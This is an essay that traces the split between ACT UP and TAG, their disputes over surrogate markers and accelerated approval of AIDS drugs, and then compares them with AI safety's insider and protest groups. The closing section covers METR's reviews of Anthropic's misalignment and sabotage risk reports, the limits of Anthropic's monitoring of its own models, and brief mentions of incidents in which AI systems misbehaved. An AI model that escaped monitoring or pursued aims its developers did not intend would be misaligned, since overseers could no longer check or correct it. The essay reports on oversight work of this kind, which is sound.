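TAG's departure is a weak explanation for ACT UP's decline. Only about a dozen people left, just over 1 percent of the attendance at a large meeting. The infighting had begun before they went, and many leaders and members were already ill or dying. Harrington is the source for this account, and he had his own reasons to describe ACT UP as failing when he left. But the deaths are not in doubt, and AIDS killed more than 41,000 Americans in 1992 alone.

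The experience of other chapters suggests that ACT UP/New York would have shrunk even if TAG's founders had stayed. ACT UP/Chicago collapsed, though Deborah Gould did not remember any large group walking out of it. ACT UP/Golden Gate kept its treatment experts and still closed in 2002. Clinton's election had removed an obvious opponent from the White House, and from 1996 the new treatment also made the crisis less urgent for Americans who could get it. AIDS deaths in New York fell by about half that year.

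The split changed what ACT UP worked on, and the group lost the people best able to negotiate over trials. Before 1992, the chapter's research agenda had gone into the details of trial design, but afterward its main campaigns were about services, prices and access. It still campaigned over experimental drugs. In July 1997, for example, an affinity group took over a Glaxo Wellcome office in Manhattan to demand wider early access to the HIV drug abacavir.

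### Where the two groups still worked together

Some activists belonged to both groups for a while. Bob Rafsky appeared in the *60 Minutes* report on TAG's foscarnet protest as a member of both. People from TAG also marched with Fisher's body.

TAG and ACT UP's joint protests against Hoffmann-La Roche in January and February 1993 followed a year of disputes with the company. Because Roche offered no wide early access to ddC, buyers clubs were selling unofficial copies. According to TAG, the company tipped off the FDA, whose investigators seized batches from clubs across the country. The FDA found that the copies contained anywhere from none of the stated dose to twice as much. In September 1992 TAG also complained that Roche had not determined the highest tolerable dose of saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor.

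The protests got Roche's attention but did not solve the dosing problem with saquinavir. In May 1997 TAG members were still shouting at Roche about why it had taken five years to find an effective dose. The FDA approved a better version of the drug that November.

Around 2000, TAG and ACT UP pursued similar goals overseas by different methods. In 1999, ACT UP and Health GAP staged a die-in at the drug industry's Washington headquarters to protest the industry's lawsuit in South Africa. In November 2000, TAG and the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African group, ran workshops in Johannesburg, Durban and Cape Town to teach activists about HIV treatment. Two months later, TAG collected 600 signatures on a letter accusing Glaxo of blocking generic drugs in Africa. ACT UP had made the same accusation when it occupied Glaxo's office in 1997.

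### The two groups in 2025 and 2026

Both groups have recently been defending programs they once pressed governments to create or expand. International health funding fell in 2025 at a scale and speed that The Global Fund's *Progress Against the World’s Deadliest Infectious Diseases Is on a Knife-Edge* (2026) calls unprecedented. The White House is seeking $2.9 billion in cuts to core HIV programs, according to The Advocate's *New York City puts free HIV self-tests in the hands of neighborhood* (2026). In July 2026 its budget office told the CDC not to renew $46 million for 96 community groups that test people for HIV and refer them to care. Roll Call's *Trump administration puts kibosh on HIV prevention funding* (2026) reports that the administration plans to send the resources to state and local health departments instead.

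TAG now works on tuberculosis and hepatitis C as well as HIV. In 2007 it received $4.7 million from the Gates Foundation for its work on tuberculosis and HIV, far more than it could have raised in its early years. It also raises money from monthly donors, an annual awards event and art sales. It has responded to the cuts mostly with expertise and lobbying. When NIAID asked for comments in 2025 on the future of its HIV trial networks, TAG recommended keeping all four. It also told a Senate committee that withheld funds and delays were a "wrecking ball" to research. In November 2026, NIAID finally invited applications for the next round of funding.

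The Office of AIDS Research published the October 2026 plan, which gives basic science and new trials a lower priority. That is close to the opposite of what Gonsalves and Harrington wanted from the office, which TAG had strengthened 33 years earlier so that someone could set priorities for all of NIH. Collins notes that the plan also leaves out the groups most at risk of HIV, whom the previous plan had named.

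ACT UP/New York still protests. In 2025 activists demonstrated in a congressional office building for PEPFAR, the US program that pays for HIV treatment abroad. ACT UP supplied the photograph of the protest in Riley's *World AIDS Day 2026* (2026). Its tactics have also spread well beyond its members. In June 2026 New Yorkers marched to the Stonewall Inn and held a die-in against health cuts (The Advocate, *Activists mark 45 years since the start of the AIDS crisis*, 2026).

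In November 2026, ACT UP joined a demonstration outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York against the public share offering of Anthropic, an AI company. Riley explains that the group was worried about the use of AI in health care.

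## How treatment activists came to disagree about fast drug approval

Activists helped persuade the FDA to approve AIDS drugs on early evidence. Within two years, TAG was asking the agency not to approve one on that basis, which infuriated most other treatment groups. Both sides were trying to work out how to tell whether a drug works without waiting for people to die.

### Surrogate markers

The first AZT trial had shown a benefit because so many people on the placebo died. John James of *AIDS Treatment News* called large trials that waited for illness or death "dinosaur trials." He wanted researchers to use a surrogate marker, a laboratory measure that stands in for illness or death. Doctors already accepted lower blood pressure as evidence that a heart drug worked, and shrinking tumors as evidence that a cancer drug did. For AIDS, the obvious choice was the CD4 count. Fauci supported it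 because, he said, "nobody can make it without CD4 cells."

Susan Ellenberg, the NIAID statistician, pointed out that a drug that raises a patient's CD4 count will not necessarily keep that patient well, even though a low count predicts that illness will soon follow. Similarly, bringing down a fever does not cure the infection causing it. The FDA had recently seen this problem with certain heart drugs, which corrected irregular heartbeats, the accepted marker, but tripled the risk of death from cardiac arrest.

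In February 1991 the FDA's antiviral committee met to decide whether CD4 counts could be used to judge if a drug worked. Anastasios Tsiatis, a Harvard statistician, had reanalyzed the first AZT trial. Patients whose CD4 counts rose on AZT did better than those whose counts did not, but the rise explained only part of the drug's benefit. Martin Delaney of Project Inform thought that was enough. He told the committee that survival trials were becoming impossible, because patients would not stay in a study for two or three years while better drugs came along. The committee unanimously accepted CD4 counts as a marker for AZT and its relatives. Epstein reports that Ellen Cooper, who had just resigned from the FDA, warned Delaney that this could do activists more harm than good.

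### Accelerated approval and ddC

The FDA approved ddI that October. After eight weeks, the CD4 counts of people who switched to it had risen by about 15, while the counts of those who stayed on AZT kept falling. A year later the finished trial confirmed that switching gave a modest benefit, so relying on CD4 counts seemed to have been the right decision.

San Francisco activists had meanwhile proposed a new kind of approval. A company could start selling a drug on marker evidence, and insurers would pay for it, but the company would have to run further trials. If these showed no benefit, the FDA would withdraw the drug. The activists preferred this to parallel track, which depended on companies being willing to give their drugs away. Vice President Dan Quayle's Competitiveness Council, which wanted fewer rules for business, also liked the idea. David Barr in New York was less keen because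 he feared researchers would no longer be able to collect good data. The FDA adopted the policy in 1992 and called it accelerated approval, avoiding the word "conditional," which might have given insurers a reason not to pay.

In June 1992, Hoffmann-La Roche's ddC became the first drug approved under the policy. Underground chemists could make ddC from common ingredients, and the director of a New York buyers club estimated that as many as 10,000 people were taking bootleg versions by late 1991. Small trials suggested that CD4 counts rose more on ddC and AZT together than on AZT alone. But Harrington points out in *Access versus Answers* (1996) that in the only solid trial with deaths to compare, twice as many people died in the first year on ddC alone as on AZT.

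Mark Harrington had a vote at the FDA hearing as the community representative. Harrington (2001), in *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, recalls that activists debated ddC in a hotel room the night before. He had seen nothing to convince him the drug worked. But patients had few other options and most activists wanted it, so he decided his job was to represent them, and voted for ddC in combination with AZT. He voted against ddC alone to ease his conscience.

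Roche promised follow-up studies but did not carry them out, according to TAG. The company was already selling the drug and had little to gain from a trial that might show it was useless. The FDA commissioner, David Kessler, had said he could put "the genie back in the bottle" if the evidence failed. But withdrawing one of only three approved HIV drugs would have been hard.

### Three trials

The trials that divided the activists gave these results:

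| Trial | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ACTG 019 | AZT at the lower dose (453 people) and placebo (428) | 2.4% and 7.7% developed AIDS in about 55 weeks |
| Concorde | AZT at once (877 people) and AZT deferred until symptoms (872) | 92% and 93% were alive after three years |
| ACTG 155 | AZT, ddC, and both together | 42%, 43% and 39% became seriously ill or died |

The ACTG 019 trial had led the FDA's advisers to recommend AZT for people without symptoms. During that year, the drug prevented AIDS in about one of every 19 people who took it. Tripling the dose worked no better. Of the 457 people who took the larger dose, 14 developed AIDS, compared with 11 on the lower dose, according to NIAID's *Understanding AZT and AIDS*.

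The researchers stopped the trial early because of this result, but their European colleagues were less impressed. Anthony Pinching, a British immunologist, thought the Americans had concluded more than their data supported. The trial could not show whether AZT had a lasting effect or merely delayed AIDS until the virus became resistant. British, Irish and French researchers therefore continued with Concorde, a similar trial, though they let participants with CD4 counts under 500 switch to AZT.

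Concorde's first results came out in April 1993. Average CD4 counts, which were supposed to predict illness and survival, were 35 higher with early AZT than with deferred AZT, according to the Pink Sheet. But people who started early did not live longer, and there was no significant difference in how many became ill.

Starting a drug early can delay AIDS without helping people live longer than they would if they started it later. Suppose AZT holds the disease back for one year, whenever a person starts it, and then stops working. Without treatment, a man would develop AIDS in year four and die in year six. If he starts AZT at once, he develops AIDS in year five and dies in year seven. If he waits until he develops AIDS in year four, AZT still gives him an extra year, and he also dies in year seven. Researchers comparing the two approaches would conclude that early treatment was better if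 they stopped the trial in the middle of year four, but they would find no difference in survival if they waited to count deaths.

A trial in US veterans' hospitals fits this pattern. *A controlled trial of early versus late treatment with zidovudine* reports that 28 of the 170 people who started AZT early developed AIDS, compared with 48 of the 168 who started late. But 23 people died in the early group and 20 in the late group. Paul Volberding, who had led ACTG 019, also found that its participants had gained only a temporary benefit when he followed them for longer.

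Project Inform and many American researchers disputed Concorde's result. Participants had taken twice what was by then the standard dose. Also, 282 of the 872 people in the deferred group had switched to AZT before they became ill. The researchers still counted them as deferred under the intent-to-treat rule, which keeps people in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whatever they later take. The rule keeps the groups comparable but can hide a drug's effect if many people switch.

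Switching probably does not explain Concorde's result. Only about a third of the deferred group switched, so most of any benefit from early AZT should still have been visible, unless those who switched had the most to gain. Survival was also slightly higher in the deferred group, so a large benefit is unlikely.

### The argument over ACTG 155

ACTG 155 tested ddC combined with AZT, the use for which the FDA had approved ddC, in people who had already taken AZT. Margaret Fischl, who led the trial, presented it in Berlin in June 1993. Those on both drugs had a larger rise in CD4 counts, but the difference in illness and death was small enough to be due to chance. Fischl emphasized that the combination did seem to help people who had started with counts between 150 and 300. "You have staked your career on these drugs," Barr shouted at her. "I have staked my life." NIAID issued a press release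 making the same point as Fischl, then replaced it with a more sober one.

The activists accused Fischl of searching for a group in which the trial had succeeded. Her team replied that it had chosen the three CD4 ranges in June 1992, before looking at the main results. That answers the charge of choosing them afterward, but testing three groups still makes a false positive more likely. If a treatment has no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result among three separate groups is about one in seven, compared with one in 20 for a single group. Harrington added that the group in which Fischl reported a benefit had the fewest illnesses and deaths, so its result was the least reliable.

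The researchers also ran an analysis that stopped counting people two months after they quit treatment, and in that analysis the combination worked. Martin Hirsch, one of the investigators, said that as a doctor he wanted to know whether a drug helped patients while they were taking it, not six months after they had stopped. That is reasonable, but the method can mislead because people may stop a toxic treatment when they are already frail. If frail people quit the more toxic treatment in greater numbers, those who remain on it will look healthier even if it does nothing for them. Fischl and her colleagues warned that the analysis was biased.

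Fischl may have been partly right about the drugs, since ACTG 175 later found that the combination helped people new to AZT. But ACTG 155 had not shown this, and in 1993 patients had no good way to know whether to take ddC. That June a panel of experts advised people with counts between 300 and 500 to start AZT, but called waiting "an equally valid option."

TAG concluded that the trials had been too small. Researchers had designed them to find a drug that was far better than AZT, so the trials could easily miss one that was somewhat better or worse. In September 1993, TAG opposed full approval for ddC, which it had supported the year before. The following May, TAG member Gregg Gonsalves sat on the FDA panel for d4T and refused to vote for accelerated approval. In response to questions from the panel's chair, Deborah Cotton, FDA official David Feigal said that evidence was allowed but not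 required. The FDA approved d4T in June.

### The saquinavir dispute

Roche's next drug was saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor to reach trials. These drugs keep new HIV particles from maturing, so the particles cannot infect other cells. But the body absorbed only about 4 percent of a dose of saquinavir. In 1992 Harrington questioned the dose at a meeting of the ACTG committee he sat on. The chair and the lead investigator went into the hallway with Roche's representative to look at some papers. They came back and told the committee that the dose was fine.

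The resulting trial, ACTG 229, lasted 24 weeks and enrolled 302 people. Markers improved most in those who took saquinavir with AZT and ddC, but only 99 people took all three drugs. Saquinavir with AZT did about as well as ddC with AZT. In the summer of 1994 Roche prepared to seek accelerated approval for saquinavir.

On June 16 members of TAG and three other groups wrote to Kessler asking him not to invite an application yet. Treatment Action Group's *Letter to David Kessler* (1994) argues that too few people had taken saquinavir for long enough to show that it was safe, and that nobody had tested whether CD4 counts and virus levels predicted the benefit of a protease inhibitor. It also argues that the planned follow-up trials were too small, and that if the FDA approved the drug, researchers might be ethically obliged to compare every later protease inhibitor with it without knowing whether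 it worked.

TAG proposed a large simple trial. Anyone with HIV and a CD4 count under 500 could join and would be randomly assigned to saquinavir or a placebo. Unlike people in an ordinary placebo trial, they could also take any approved drugs. Patients who had run out of treatments, or whose counts were below 50, could get saquinavir without joining the trial. TAG first estimated that the trial would need 18,000 people, and Time's *Let's Not Be Too Hasty* reported that it would take two to five years.

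That number was less excessive than it sounds. In early 1995 Roche was running a trial of about 900 people who had already taken AZT, designed to detect a fall in the yearly rate of illness and death from 25 percent to 12 percent. But the only earlier trial to show a benefit in such patients had found a reduction of about 15 percent, which would mean a fall from 25 percent to about 21 percent. By the standard formula, Roche would have needed about 13,000 people to detect that smaller difference just as reliably.

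Roche faxed the letter to other activist groups, and many were outraged. *Barron's* then ran a cover story quoting Spencer Cox of TAG on the risks of fast approval. "We were naive," Cox told *Time*. "There are standards for a reason." *TAG, ACT UP in Hot Fax War* (Thomas, 1994) describes an unsigned leaflet at an ACT UP/New York meeting that called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite." Jeff Getty of ACT UP/Golden Gate had expected to have a protease inhibitor in his medicine cabinet by November.

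Delaney led the opposition. Project Inform's statement defending accelerated approval won support from more than 50 groups around the country, according to POZ's *Protease Inhibited*. Its supporters had a strong case. A person with almost no CD4 cells in 1994 could not wait for a trial that might end in 1999. They might reasonably take a drug that had a fair chance of working, and they had little to lose if no other treatment was left. Accelerated approval also made insurers pay, whereas a company could keep a free program as small as it liked. Some activists argued that small companies would stay out of AIDS research if they had to pay for long trials before selling anything. If better drugs arrived, participants might also leave a five-year trial before it produced a result.

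Staley (1995), in *Start Making Sense*, made the best argument for TAG. He described himself as a typical "self-empowered" patient, a white gay man with a good doctor, who read the newsletters and could make an educated guess about a new drug, but most people with HIV could not do this. In public clinics in New York, Newark and Miami, he wrote, patients got AZT until they could no longer tolerate it or died. Doctors there would not prescribe newer drugs without proof that they helped, so approving a drug without that proof did little for these patients. A trial that clearly showed whether a drug worked would help far more people.

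Delaney's argument was most convincing for people close to death, and Staley's for the larger number who could expect to live for several years and had to decide when to start treatment. Brenda Lein of Project Inform thought the two groups disagreed because she answered hotline calls from people who wanted drugs, while TAG's members "talk to each other." Many of TAG's members had HIV themselves and rejected this explanation.

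Part of the quarrel came from TAG's wording. The June letter proposed the trial "instead of the traditional expanded access program," so other activists had reason to fear that very sick people would not get the drug, even though the letter also provided for those with no options left. By September TAG was calling for expanded access as a routine part of testing a drug. In *A Report to the FDA Antiviral Drugs Advisory Committee*, Cox, Davidson and colleagues (1994) also supported accelerated approval but complained that the FDA had no way to make companies keep their promises. TAG wanted follow-up trials to be under way before a drug was approved. Cox had also suggested fining companies that broke their promises, though Kessler doubted that he had the authority to do so.

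More than 40 groups presented their views at an FDA hearing that month. Activists from the Midwest and the South insisted that activists in New York and San Francisco did not speak for them. Kessler kept accelerated approval and promised companies clearer rules.

### Saquinavir, ritonavir and indinavir

Roche did not get early approval. Harrington gives TAG part of the credit, but Staley wrote that the letter had been unnecessary because the FDA had already told the company it was moving too soon. The campaign had a clearer effect on Roche's trials. The company rejected the large simple trial, but it expanded one of its main studies from 1,500 people to 3,000 and agreed to an expanded access program for 4,000.

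Protease inhibitors were hard to manufacture, so the three companies' early access programs held lotteries. In the summer of 1995, about 18,500 people entered for about 3,600 places. Harrington regretted that Roche did not follow the people who lost. Since chance had decided who got Roche's drug, saquinavir, comparing the death rates of winners and losers would have shown whether it worked, without denying it to anyone who could otherwise have had it.

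When Roche applied for approval of saquinavir that year, TAG supported the application. Harrington told the FDA's committee that the company had substantially met TAG's conditions, although the dose might still be too low. TAG's *Giving Away the Farm* notes that the group even favored approving the drug for use alone in patients who could not take other drugs. The committee recommended it only for use in combination, and the FDA approved it in December 1995.

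A trial of Abbott's ritonavir provided the proof that TAG had been asking for. The company randomly assigned 1,090 people with advanced AIDS to ritonavir or a placebo and let them take other approved drugs as well. After about six months, 4.8 percent of those on ritonavir had died, compared with 8.4 percent of those on the placebo, a reduction of about 43 percent.

Harrington wrote that TAG had designed this trial, and the trial's use of a placebo on top of ordinary treatment matches the 1994 proposal. He did not say how much of the design was Cox's. Cox had signed the letter to Kessler, argued for the idea in public and taken much of the abuse for it. According to Treatment Action Group, he was in tears when Abbott presented the results on February 1, 1996. Four weeks later he sat on the FDA committee that considered the drug, ritonavir. He was well qualified, but he was judging a trial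 that his own organization said it had designed. The FDA gave ritonavir full approval the day after the committee met.

The FDA gave Merck's indinavir accelerated approval two weeks later, based on marker evidence. By then researchers had a better marker than the CD4 count: viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood. Scientists had learned that HIV makes hundreds of millions of copies of itself every day, even in people who feel well, so a fall in viral load showed directly that a drug was stopping the virus from multiplying. TAG had warned in 1994 that only trials that also counted illness and death could show whether such a fall meant longer life. In February 1997 researchers stopped a large trial of indinavir with AZT and 3TC early, because people taking all three drugs were doing better than those taking only AZT and 3TC. The trial confirmed indinavir's benefit within a year of its approval,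 which was the purpose of requiring trials after accelerated approval.

Treatment Action Group reported that by 2002 the AIDS death rate in the United States and other rich countries had fallen by two thirds in seven years. These gains came from combinations of three drugs and did not last for everyone. Cox started ritonavir early in 1996 and later switched to indinavir, but by the end of September the amount of virus in his blood was almost back to its starting level.

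### Whose predictions held

TAG was right about the companies. Roche did not prove that ddC worked, yet in August 1994 the FDA extended the drug's approval to cover use on its own. Gonsalves had correctly warned that the follow-up trial of d4T was too small to give a clear answer, but the FDA still gave d4T full approval.

TAG was also right about saquinavir's dose. According to POZ's *Roche Trap*, Project Inform joined TAG in attacking the weak version before Roche replaced it, and the two groups demanded that Roche cut its price by seven eighths.

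Harrington argues that it was lucky saquinavir was not approved in 1994, because thousands of people would have taken a weak drug for a year or more, and their virus might have become resistant to ritonavir and indinavir as well. This is plausible, but Roche's own trial showed in 1996 that saquinavir with another drug prolonged survival in people with advanced disease, so some people who died in 1995 might have lived long enough to get the better drugs. Nobody knows whether early approval would have helped more people in this way than it harmed through resistance.

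But TAG expected the protease inhibitors to have small or moderate effects, so it wanted a very large trial. Ritonavir worked so well that a trial of about 1,100 people showed its benefit in six months. Delaney, who had said in 1991 that survival trials would soon be impossible, was also wrong. Patients did join them, and an effective drug made them short. He was right that a laboratory marker could safely speed up approval, though the best marker for this was viral load, not the CD4 count he had defended.

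Project Inform's belief in early treatment also turned out to be sounder than the Concorde trial's results suggested. AZT alone gave no lasting benefit to people with early infection, but a later review, *When to start antiretroviral therapy*, recommends starting modern treatment as soon as possible.

TAG's complaint about follow-up trials is still current. In *Strengthening the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (2021), ICER, a US institute that assesses the value of medicines, lists late and inadequate confirmatory studies among the policy's problems and recommends choosing surrogate markers more carefully. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval, which is almost exactly what TAG had asked for in September 1994.

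### Had TAG been co-opted?

Critics saw TAG's change of mind as co-optation. Activists who had once called placebo trials unethical were now proposing one that would give thousands of people a placebo. Some spent time in Fauci's laboratory to learn about basic research, and he told *The Advocate* that it was "gratifying" that activists had "come around to support us." G'dali Braverman of ACT UP/Golden Gate thought they had started "trying to think like a scientist" and were losing sight of patients who needed a drug now.

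Company influence is a poor explanation for why TAG moved away from fast approval. If officials or companies had won TAG over, its demands should have become easier to meet, but it wanted Roche to pay for a much larger trial before selling its drug, and it accused the FDA of failing to enforce its own rules. Roche disliked TAG's letter enough to send it to the group's rivals. Delaney had always held a position closer to what the companies wanted, and his group had accepted far more of their money than TAG had.

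The timing of TAG's positions also suggests that evidence influenced them. TAG supported ddC in 1992, when CD4 counts seemed to have predicted ddI's benefit. It turned against full approval in 1993, after Concorde and ACTG 155, then supported saquinavir in 1995, once larger trials were under way. TAG asked for a broader approval than the FDA's advisers recommended, which it probably would not have done if it had simply adopted regulators' caution.

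Besides evidence, personal experience influenced TAG's members. Harrington's former partner, Jay Funk, died of AIDS in February 1994, and Harrington wrote that afterward he no longer felt like going along with the majority. TAG's members had also spent years among statisticians and come to share many of their standards. Garance Franke-Ruta, a TAG member, worried about this, saying that the more activists learned about what was possible, the less they felt able to ask for.

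Delaney disagreed with TAG even though he had seen the same trials and knew many of the same scientists. The data could show that CD4 counts were a poor guide, but could not settle how much risk a dying person should be free to take, or how long others should wait for a clear answer. TAG had answered those questions for patients who had not chosen it to represent them. Harrington had spent the night before the 1992 ddC vote arguing with other activists in a hotel room, but he later said it was a mistake not to have consulted them more widely before going to Kessler.

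## The insider and protest wings of AI safety

TAG's critics thought its members had grown too close to the scientists and officials they were meant to challenge. AI protesters make a similar charge against the many people in AI safety who work at AI companies, at government institutes or at organizations that test companies' models. The protesters belong to a few small groups that want governments to pause or ban the most advanced AI. The two wings mostly developed separately. The only clear split between organizations came inside the protest wing, over whether to break the law.

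### The insiders

For years, people in AI safety mostly talked to each other and to the executives and policymakers they knew. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, explains that this was partly deliberate, because they feared publicity would start a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They had some reason to worry. Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* warned a wide audience of the danger, but it also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

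Many of them took jobs at the companies in that race. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety staff with getting companies to devote substantial computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Others worked with governments. The UK's AI Security Institute hired researchers from leading companies to test new models, and advocates inside regulatory bodies helped put testing and transparency requirements into the European Union's AI Act of 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also required companies to disclose some information.

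Some of these gains did not last. Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU has postponed some of the Act's main requirements.

METR, a US nonprofit, belongs to a third group of insiders, the outside evaluators. It measures what the most advanced models can do and reviews companies' assessments of the danger. It does not work for the companies, but it can see unpublished information only if they agree to share it.

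By the autumn of 2026, some insiders had moved toward the protesters' main demand. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes how a number of researchers and industry leaders had come to think that companies should soon slow down. One was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. Cotra, who studies AI risk, attributes the change to a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved and to the speed of recent progress. Protesters had been asking for a slowdown since 2023, but they may have had little influence on this change.

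### The protest and campaign groups

Four groups are the best known. They differ most in whether they demonstrate and whether they are willing to break the law.

| Group | Demand | Methods | Lawbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems | Small protests, meetings with politicians | Forbidden |
| PauseAI US | The same pause | Small protests, lobbying | Forbidden |
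| Stop AI | A permanent ban | Blockades, interrupting events | Nonviolent lawbreaking is a main tactic |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence | Advertising, lobbying lawmakers | Does not hold protests |

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023 as a network of local groups. He took the idea of a pause from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organization, had published that March. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads PauseAI US. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* called such groups "anti-AI." PauseAI objected that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists and that many work in AI development.

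Stop AI, which began in 2024, opposes artificial general intelligence, usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In February 2025 police arrested three of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Later that year, someone from the San Francisco public defender's office jumped on stage at an event to serve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to appear at a trial of Stop AI protesters.

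ControlAI is harder to classify because it uses an insider's method but is as critical of the AI safety establishment as the protesters are. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI startup, in 2023, and once flew a blimp over an international summit on AI safety. Its main achievement is getting members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Its published plan includes more than 500 words attacking Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which is the main funder of both the field and Transformer.

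AI safety protests are small. In March 2026 demonstrators gathered outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for Stop the AI Race. Transformer estimated the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. By comparison, ACT UP brought about 1,000 people to NIH in 1990. Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting."

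### Where the groups came from

Stop AI comes closest to being a breakaway group. According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it because PauseAI's leaders would not let them take illegal direct action. This is only PauseAI's account, but it fits the two groups' rules. The more confrontational members left a group that wanted to stay within the law, whereas in ACT UP/New York the members who preferred technical work left the protesters.

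PauseAI US is legally separate from PauseAI and has its own leaders and approach, but it did not form through a split. The two share a name and a demand, so the public can easily mistake them for one organization.

The best-known departure in AI safety came in 2021, when a group of senior OpenAI employees left and founded Anthropic, a rival company. No large group of insiders has left an AI safety organization to start a protest movement.

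The people in the two wings still have much in common. Elmore and Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher who leads PauseAI's British group, both came from the older AI safety community and from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Effective altruists supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. Elmore has since grown more critical of both communities.

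Some well-known insiders have also turned to the public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, spent decades treating mass persuasion as a distraction. They then wrote a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026. The next month, Soares spoke at the protest outside Anthropic.

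Stop AI has been hostile even to people who share its fears. In February 2025 one of its protesters got on stage at an effective altruism conference and called a speaker a murderer. The speaker, Neil Buddy Shah, chaired the trust that helps govern Anthropic. In April a protester shouted at an event with Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who has warned of the same dangers. The group has also criticized Yudkowsky online.

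### Do insiders make companies look safer than they are?

Protesters worry about "safetywashing," in which a company uses its safety work to improve its image while it keeps building more powerful models. Felix de Simone, organizing director of PauseAI US, compares AI companies with Exxon, which knew the effects of fossil fuels and lied about them. He complains that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good guys and bad guys, even though all of them are in the same race.

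Some insiders share part of this worry. In a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts, Daniel Filan of METR said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, you might think "something was going wrong." Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said outsiders cannot easily tell whether to trust people's stated motives when those motives keep leading them to seek power.

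In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed things Anthropic had done that seemed to contradict its concern for safety. For example, it had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and given Congress a draft bill that would override parts of state AI laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz 2026) reproduces Amodei's reply. Amodei agreed that some of these were mistakes but said that Anthropic had made many sacrifices for safety, such as supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. His strategy is a "race to the top," in which a responsible company raises the standard for the whole industry. He said this works far better if the company is at the frontier.

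Anthropic's sacrifices are evidence that its concern for safety is more than publicity. But Calvin objected partly to the strategy itself. If a safe company has to be at the front, almost anything that keeps it there can count as safety work, including buying more computing power and speeding up research. Amodei's list also cannot show whether AI would be more or less dangerous if Anthropic had never joined the race, which is what he and the protesters really disagree about.

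### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic is a good test of what an outsider can do with access that a company controls. Anthropic argues in published reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft, an internal review and written answers to questions, and let it interview staff.

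METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small, that its questions were not detailed enough, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

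Anthropic published its next report on August 14, covering the period to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low." The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the kinds of information the company redacted.

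METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, so they had less to work with than METR had had a year earlier. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. After hearing the company's comments, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

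Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They attributed this mainly to the models not yet being capable enough to do great harm, and less to the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples that the company kept out of the public version, which made them think Anthropic was worse at monitoring its models than the public evidence suggested.

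Access mattered here, because someone who read only the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring. METR could tell readers this, but readers had to take its word for it because they could not see the examples.

METR's reviews of the August report were also narrow in scope. They covered misalignment and automated research, but not the section on chemical and biological weapons. That section disclosed that for eleven months, ending in April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on conversations with contractors. According to The Next Web, this was the report's most serious disclosure.

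### Wider access and more secrets

Anthropic had meanwhile agreed to give a METR team much more access, similar to an employee's. It announced this in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, five days before the misalignment review came out. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see the unpublished information and report their conclusions to the public.

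Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

Anthropic soon used this power on METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, published on November 5. The speedup matters because a company whose models do much of its research could advance faster than anyone can check the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that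 could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

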